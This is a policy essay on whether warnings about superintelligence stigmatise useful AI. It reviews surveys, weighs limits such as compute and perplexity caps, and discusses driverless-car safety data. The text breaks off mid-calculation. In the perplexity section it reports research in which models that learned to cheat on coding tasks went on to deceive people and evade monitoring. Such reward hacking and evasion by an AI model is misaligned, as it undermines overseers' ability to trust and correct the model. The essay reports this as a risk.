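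Regular users of AI can weigh a frightening story against their own experience. Users of nuclear power and GM crops mostly couldn't, because nuclear electricity is the same as any other kind at the socket and most people who ate GM ingredients didn't know it. Suppose someone who has never used AI gives what they have heard about it the same weight as ten experiences, one of them bad. If they hear another bad story and count it as one more bad experience, their estimate of how often AI goes wrong rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. For someone who has heard the same things but has also used AI 1,000 times, with 20 bad results, the story raises the estimate only from 2.1 percent to 2.2 percent.

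Familiarity with a product reassures people only about risks they could notice by using it. Shoppers had eaten apples all their lives, but millions stopped when they heard about Alar, because their experience couldn't show whether a chemical causes cancer decades later. Similarly, people learn nothing from 1,000 helpful chatbot answers about whether a much more powerful system would stay under human control. But unlike a parent who feared Alar and had to stop buying apples, someone who fears superintelligence can keep using a chatbot without inconsistency, because the fear is about a different system, unless they think their custom pays for the next, more dangerous model.

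A consumer boycott of AI seems unlikely, but the history of nuclear power suggests a bigger danger. Stigma restricted reactors without a boycott, through local opposition, permits and government decisions. AI depends on data centres, and Lawler reports that communities are already building bipartisan coalitions against them. Much of that opposition concerns electricity and other local costs, so it isn't evidence that stigma has spread from superintelligence. But dread of superintelligence could strengthen it, and people who use chatbots every day can still vote against data centres.

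Kaplan argues that a ban on superintelligence would have to take today's leading models off the market, because no clear test separates superintelligence from existing AI. That would be a fault in how legislators drafted the ban, and it could happen even if nobody dreaded ordinary AI.

Hundreds of millions of people would object if a government took away their chatbots, which should protect the uses of AI that already exist. Uses that don't exist yet would have less protection. A system that could discover a new antibiotic, for example, has no patients to defend it until somebody builds it. The stigma on genetic engineering followed a similar pattern. Diabetics were already injecting GM insulin when Europe turned against GM food, and they kept it, while Golden Rice had no existing customers to defend it.

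## Does talk of extinction make people distrust AI in general?

Someone can believe that AI may one day kill everyone, dislike most of what they hear about it, and still want their hospital to use it to find tumours. Belief in catastrophic risk, general attitude to AI, and willingness to use or permit a particular application are separate outcomes, but many studies merge them. Existential-risk messaging, meaning public warnings that AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control, is meant to increase belief in catastrophic risk. It contributes to an overbroad stigma only if it also makes people reject uses of AI that don't carry that risk. Researchers have often measured belief in catastrophic risk but have seldom measured willingness to use or permit particular applications.

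### Doom headlines and present harms

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

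The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms: people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but there was no such drop in the third. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe whether or not they had read the headlines. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

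People who worry about an overbroad stigma predict nearly the opposite of distraction. They expect fear to spread, so that doom headlines make people more worried about today's AI, and there is a hint that this happened. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. These increases are about half to two thirds as large as the ones for catastrophe. The increase in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They registered 69 in advance, and if all 69 effects were really zero, three or four would still look significant at the usual 5 percent level.

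Thinking that AI can spread misinformation is also different from disliking AI. The second experiment asked about feelings toward AI, but the article's main text doesn't report the results. The three experiments are good evidence that extinction talk doesn't make people complacent about present harms, but they don't settle whether it turns people against AI.

### Messages that frighten and messages that mobilise

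Other studies also measured belief in catastrophe or support for policies more than general attitudes toward AI. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read a fearful article about existential risk from AI, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 percent, and it did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

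All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had a slightly larger effect than the fearful one, but the difference could be due to chance, and Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Most people who want the government to regulate medicines also take them, so support for such an agency isn't a sign of stigma.

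*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask what people thought of AI in general.

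Frightening people may not be enough to make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

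Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other groups, openly want to mobilise the public on AI's risks. Their method ranks messages only against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme might still frighten people, and the ranking doesn't measure trust in AI. They advise campaigning on jobs and children, then steering the pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophes. But complaints about jobs and children are about AI that people use today, so campaigners who follow this advice could create a broader stigma than those who talk about extinction.

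### From one fear to a general dislike

The most direct evidence on general attitudes toward AI comes from a side test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it made little difference. In the side test, they questioned 97 Americans before and after giving them a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI.

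After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and they had less faith in safety testing. For AI's effect on society, Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data fit a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

The same people barely changed their answers about AI replacing human workers. These questions included whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer an AI to a human in either job. For all these questions combined, the data were seven times more likely if answers had not changed than if they had. The results for individual questions, including the one about preferring an AI doctor, were inconclusive.

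Extinction talk seems to have damaged AI's reputation here without changing opinions of its uses, but the evidence is weak. The articles weren't only about extinction. Hou and colleagues didn't compare the readers with a control group in this part of the analysis, so some readers may have rated AI lower because they could guess the purpose of the articles. People who prefer a human doctor to an AI could also still want the doctor to use AI.

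Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a different fear in a larger experiment, with 2,142 Americans and a control group. Some participants read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than the control group did. They also rated its effect on humanity 10.5 points lower, about a third as large a drop, although the message was only about energy. The affect heuristic would predict that a worry about one effect of AI also lowers ratings of its other effects.

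People who read the energy warning said they would use AI less in future, by about 9 points on the scale, but they were no less interested in AI-controlled thermostats, fridges or washing machines. Other participants read that AI saves energy, mostly in buildings, and became more willing to pay for a chatbot, even though chatbots have almost nothing to do with saving energy in buildings. Brodeur and colleagues infer that people group very different technologies together as "AI".

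A warning about one harm, AI's energy use, can lower people's opinion of AI as a whole. It is less clear whether a warning about superintelligence would do the same, because the energy warning was about AI that people already use, and using it less is a sensible response.

### Trust in medicine, dating and warfare

People don't distrust all AI equally. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, asked a representative sample of 1,491 Americans to read about three advances in either AI or other areas of science, and then say how much they trusted each one. The gaps below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

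| Area | AI advance | Other advance | How much less people trusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer | Treating ovarian cancer with mRNA | 0.23 |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language | 0.75 |
| Relationships | Romantic chatbots | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 |

The gap was smallest for the use most like the tumour-detecting software that an overbroad stigma might threaten. Fear explained only about 7 percent of that gap, which could be due to chance, while a lack of excitement explained nearly half. The comparisons aren't very even, though, because a romantic chatbot is a product that someone might find creepy, while the brain chemistry of love is only a fact about people. Part of the largest gap would probably remain even if the chatbot used no AI.

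Research on health care also suggests that people distinguish between uses. The review *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* reports that people seem to accept AI more readily in radiology and dermatology than in surgery, where mistakes feel more serious. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, a survey of patients and others, found that people who saw more risk in medical AI were not necessarily less willing to accept it. In a Singapore survey, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 51 percent had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm humans and 62 percent had some or a lot of hope that it would improve the quality of life, so at least 13 percent had both.

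People distinguish less between uses of AI when the question is about regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and stronger among people who saw AI as risky. It was weakest in India and China, and the result in China could be due to chance.

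That consistency might come from one general fear of AI. But surveillance and autonomous weapons are frightening for their own reasons, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't include a use as benign as reading scans. People who want safety to come first also don't necessarily want a ban.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. So at least 20 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

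Not everyone who fears for human survival wants to stop AI. Thirty percent of Americans said companies should stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred that companies slow down. So at least 43 percent were concerned about survival but didn't choose to stop. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent).

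General opinion of AI is nevertheless poor. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey from June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

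Some online research has found more positive views of AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which most people were optimistic about it. People more familiar with technology were more favourable, so an online sample could easily be skewed towards favourable views. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly biased.

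People also make distinctions when asked specific questions that questions about AI in general miss. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 percent thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 percent thought it was that risky for the average American. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative, so a poor general opinion of AI doesn't reliably predict what people will do with it.

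### Why two fears can rise together

In Pew's 2021 survey, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Warnings of extinction moved from specialist circles to the front pages over the same years, so they may have contributed to the shift, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

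It isn't clear that fear of catastrophe rose along with general dislike of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in late 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60 percent in various polls, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent comes from a different question. It's also hard to tell from the timing whether the warnings caused the dislike. In August 2023, Pew found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. That was three months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, but also nine months after ChatGPT was released. The figure was the same in 2026, after three more years of warnings. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September, although warnings about rogue AI agents had made news in between.

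Even if fear of extinction and dislike of AI had risen together, something else could have caused both, such as distrust of AI companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half distrust the companies. Of those 500, 90 percent fear extinction and 80 percent dislike AI. Of the other 500, 50 percent fear extinction and 20 percent dislike AI. Within each half, fear of extinction is unrelated to dislike of AI. Yet in the whole group, 59 percent of those who fear extinction dislike AI, compared with 30 percent of those who don't. If distrust of the companies spread to more people, fear of extinction and dislike of AI would both rise without either causing the other.

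Distrust of AI companies is common enough to be a plausible cause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used American survey data from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI. This is only a correlation too, and it could run the other way, since someone convinced that a company might kill everyone has good reason to distrust it. Distrust of government may add to the unease. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to rein in AI, with little difference between the parties.

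Worry about jobs is another plausible cause of distrust. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on employment. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI could dislike it without having any view on superintelligence. Yet AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, a puzzle that Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) took as the starting point for their survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

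Data centres have produced the clearest political backlash, and in November 2026 American voters voted against them in local ballot measures. Opponents commonly object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons would probably also vote against an aluminium smelter that used as much power. Blaming extinction talk for the votes would require evidence that people oppose AI data centres more than similar buildings unconnected to AI, and that warnings about extinction widen the difference.

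Data centres may themselves be making people dislike AI. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a short text about AI's energy use lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on humanity. The evidence that extinction talk has the same effect is weaker, since the Doomsday test was much smaller and its analysis had no control group.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would assign people at random to read one of four texts of equal length:

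- a narrow warning, which says that superintelligence could cause extinction and that today's medical and scientific AI is a different matter
- a broad warning, which says that "AI" could kill everyone and makes no distinctions
- a warning about jobs or energy, with no mention of extinction
- an article about something else entirely

Researchers would then measure all three outcomes separately. For the third, they would ask whether hospitals should use AI to find tumours, whether laboratories should use it to look for antibiotics, and whether the participants planned to keep using chatbots. They should also make some of the choices real, for instance by letting people divide $10 between two medical charities, only one of which uses AI. They should repeat all the questions a month later, when people have had time to forget which answers the text seemed meant to encourage.

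Suppose 60 percent of those who read the unrelated article would let a hospital use the tumour software. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent, the researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group, or 6,200 in all. They might recruit 8,000 to allow for people who don't come back after a month, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

If the narrow warning reduced support for the tumour software, people who fear an overbroad stigma would be right about how it arises, and careful wording wouldn't be enough to prevent it. If only the broad warning reduced support, campaigners could avoid most of the damage by saying exactly what they want to ban. If the warning about jobs or energy reduced support as much as either of these, talk of extinction would not be especially to blame. Reading one text can't reproduce the effect of years of campaigning, so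 a second experiment could run advertisements for several months in randomly chosen towns and compare those towns with the rest.

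## Can superintelligence be separated from the AI people want?

Campaigners can limit a warning to superintelligence only if a line separates it from the AI that people want to keep. The public has to be able to understand that line, and inspectors have to be able to check whether a company has crossed it. Nuclear technology has a fairly good line, because a country can run power stations without making bomb material. Most lines proposed for AI are either hard to check or easy to get around.

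### Reactors and chatbots compared

Reactor fuel and bomb uranium are the same element, but an inspector can tell them apart by measuring the share of uranium-235. A general-purpose AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model can do. The same file may help one person do algebra and another break into a bank's computers. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it, and tests can miss abilities. Specialised systems are easier to judge. An inspector could confirm from the training data that software trained only on chest scans can't write computer code.

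Enriching reactor fuel to bomb grade takes only about half as much work as enriching the fuel in the first place, but it requires a centrifuge plant. The comparable step in AI may need no new equipment. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training process rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o3 scores 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

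Nobody knows how much more work it would take to get from today's models to superintelligence. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter.

Inspectors may notice if a nuclear fuel plant switches to making bomb material. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but from outside, training a new model looks much like running a chatbot. Companies can also keep a finished model to themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model was markedly more capable than the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The public learned this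 only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, which they can't do with uranium.

Ordinary power stations never need bomb-grade uranium, but it is less clear whether people can have most of AI's benefits without superintelligence. Software already finds tumours and predicts protein shapes, though general-purpose models tend to gain useful and dangerous skills together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that as OpenAI's models got better at predicting text, they gained expert-level cybersecurity skills and then produced results on open mathematical problems.

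OpenAI's leaders base their largest promises on much stronger AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) plan to build an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth (AGI is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work). They also argue that researchers need such systems to make AI safe. They sell AI, so they have a financial reason to believe this.

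On these four points, general-purpose AI seems to deserve more suspicion than reactors did. People living near a power station could know that its fuel would never explode like a bomb, whoever ran the plant. Nobody can give a similar assurance about the next general-purpose model, because its developers don't fully know what it will be able to do until they have trained it. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid all such models, as with the untested jars of food.

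Atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people before anyone built a nuclear power station, while superintelligence doesn't exist and may prove harder to build, or safer, than people fear. A model that millions of people have used for a year is also fairly well understood, and its weights don't change unless somebody trains it further. Using it brings superintelligence closer mainly by earning money for its developer. This is a good defence of existing chatbots, though a weaker one if anybody can download the weights and continue the training. It hardly applies to new, more capable models, and training those does deserve more suspicion than running a power station, for much the same reason that enrichment plants do.

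### Banning superintelligence by name

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is the simplest proposal. It had 71,390 signatures by late 2026 and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

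This wording does not cover useful AI such as tumour detectors, which do one task, or today's chatbots, which still do worse than skilled people at some tasks. The organisers also say they want AI tools, and they suggest in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that such tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems.

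The same wording could miss dangerous systems. An AI that surpassed every human at hacking, virology and AI research but wrote poor novels and misread people's moods might not outperform everyone on "essentially all" tasks, yet it could still be very hard to control. Inspectors can also test a model against this definition only once it exists, and the statement is meant to stop anyone from developing such a model. They would need some earlier sign that a company was getting close.

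### Counting computation

A limit on training compute, the amount of arithmetic that chips do to train a model, could provide that sign. Inspectors could estimate compute from how many chips a company runs and for how long. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already uses such a threshold. It requires safety disclosures for models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", but doesn't ban them.

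Tumour detectors fall far below that threshold, but so do some of the most capable general-purpose models. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban on training above 10^26 operations would not have covered any of these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

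A limit of 10^24 would probably catch them, but it would also catch ESM3, a model for designing proteins that took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. And the limit would have to keep falling as methods improved. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of those chips can do about 10^23 useful operations in a year, so they would need roughly 1,000 years to reach California's threshold. They could still train AlphaFold 2, the system that transformed the prediction of protein shapes, in about 11 days. A hospital with more chips could keep them if it accepted monitoring. The rule is easy to understand and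 fairly easy to check, but it would mean inspecting many laboratories and businesses to stop a few companies.

### Allowing only tools

Another approach is to permit AI that works as a tool. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, the generality to do many kinds of task, and the autonomy to act without supervision. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. AlphaFold excels at one task and takes no actions of its own, while a driverless car is autonomous but narrow.

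This proposal would cover AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks such as writing software. Many people already want these. Chatbots are also easy to turn into simple agents, because a short program can feed a chatbot's answers back to it and let it run commands. An inspector who examined only the model might find no difference between the chatbot and the agent.

Narrow AI can be dangerous too, though not in the way that people fear superintelligence would be. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that when they told a drug-design system to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A rule that allowed all narrow AI would allow that system, but banning the system would deprive chemists of a way to find medicines.

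### Capping perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to exceed them until they were better able to understand and monitor AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

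Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. Before each piece of text, or token, the model gives every possible token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is 2.83, which is the model's perplexity. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Here it is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

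According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that these scores are logarithms and that OpenAI measured them on text from its own code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If companies had agreed on a limit 0.05 below their current score, they would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

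A perplexity limit would spare tumour detectors, which don't predict text, and any chatbot already above the limit. Its main weakness is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this objection and published his own company's figures. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports these numbers for OpenAI's models from Kaplan's data:

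| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also objects that the limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. That could make AI less safe, because a model may learn to earn rewards by cheating. According to 极客慢生活, in research Anthropic published in 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

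Companies could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. However capable the model is, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Even honest companies would struggle to compare scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing a model's vocabulary is enough to change its perplexity. If one model splits "football" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If another treats the word as one token with a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per letter on a shared set of texts, and Larsen and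 colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

The limit might still slow AI down. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over reliably, partly because companies facing a limit would put more effort into other methods.

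Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit anyway, as a first standard that companies could tighten later. They worry most that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit, so they would also restrict research on those methods. Lorica reports that Kaplan also warns that a limit would give companies time to find such methods. Kaplan wants limits to also account for a model's overall ability after training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

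There is no limit for companies to break yet. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since they do propose a way to set some, but a limit that companies can loosen as they go is much weaker than a taboo.

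It would also be hard to build public feeling around a loss of 0.75, because even specialists can't say what such a number means in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### What chemists may make

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids much of this difficulty by banning purposes. Its definition of chemical weapons covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. The types and quantities of a chemical must also be consistent with its owner's stated purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

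Under this rule, a strong taboo on chemical weapons has coexisted with a huge chemical industry. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but companies still make millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics and foam. The rule also covers new poisons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals didn't include it, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. By 2023, member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But the treaty doesn't always prevent attacks. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns.

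A similar rule would suit AI that people might misuse. A government could forbid people from using AI to design nerve agents while still letting chemists use the same software to find medicines. The test of type and quantity would also help with specialised systems. If a company said it was using 100,000 advanced chips to train a tumour detector, inspectors would have good reason to doubt it.

The general purpose criterion doesn't work for superintelligence because the feared catastrophe doesn't require a bad purpose. A company could build superintelligence hoping to cure cancer and still lose control of it. The test of quantity fails too, because almost any amount of computing is consistent with building a better general-purpose assistant.

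The convention's stricter rules for the most dangerous chemicals are a closer model for a ban on superintelligence. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of nerve agents, mustard gas and a few similar substances, and only for research, medicine or protection against attack. Diplomats could write that list because chemists knew the structure of sarin and could test a sample for it. Nobody knows an equivalent way to identify superintelligence, so a treaty would have to use a stand-in, such as a count of computing operations or a test score.

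## What would an overbroad AI stigma cost, and what would a narrow one risk?

Any workable limit on superintelligence would probably block some useful AI or miss some dangerous AI. The harm from blocking useful AI depends on how much good it would have done. Many of the expected benefits have not yet appeared, but driverless cars have a safety record that researchers can check.

### Driverless cars

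Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group that insurers fund, compared the cars with human drivers in four cities over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

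Self-driving car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers used their judgement to keep only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 for driverless Waymo cars. With so few crashes, the results for single cities are unreliable. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* points out, so nobody can calculate whether their cars are as safe.

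Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it used crash reports that the government requires, and its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the institute's. The results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

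It is harder to tell whether driverless cars kill fewer people. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of American driving, so only about three people would have died if humans had driven the distance Waymo covered. The drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but a few bad crashes could reverse the comparison. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, accuses the industry of claiming to save lives before it has enough data.

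Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, also expects people to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, which no reasonable human driver would have done. Koopman warns that if crashes like this keep happening, good statistics may not save the industry's reputation.

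Some alarm at a strange crash is justified, because every car in a fleet runs similar software and may share the flaw. But California responded narrowly, suspending Cruise's permits while Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city. Cruise later gave up its driverless taxis.

### California's freeway ban

California imposed a similarly specific restriction in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

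Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction area, but the problem wasn't new. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May, reported more than a dozen similar intrusions in June, and then resumed the rides. The regulator couldn't take reassurance from Waymo's safety statistics either, because the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison leave out freeways.

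The restriction on Waymo's freeway driving is a response to repeated failures, not stigma. It covers only the roads where the failures happened, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that it will end once Waymo corrects them. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test its cars on freeways with a specialist on board. Banning the cars from city streets too, where they have a good record, would have been overbroad.

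### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose a scare took Waymo's cars off the road for a year. Waymo says they drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Assume that human drivers would cover all of those miles instead, and that both crash rates stay the same. The number of extra crashes with injuries would be

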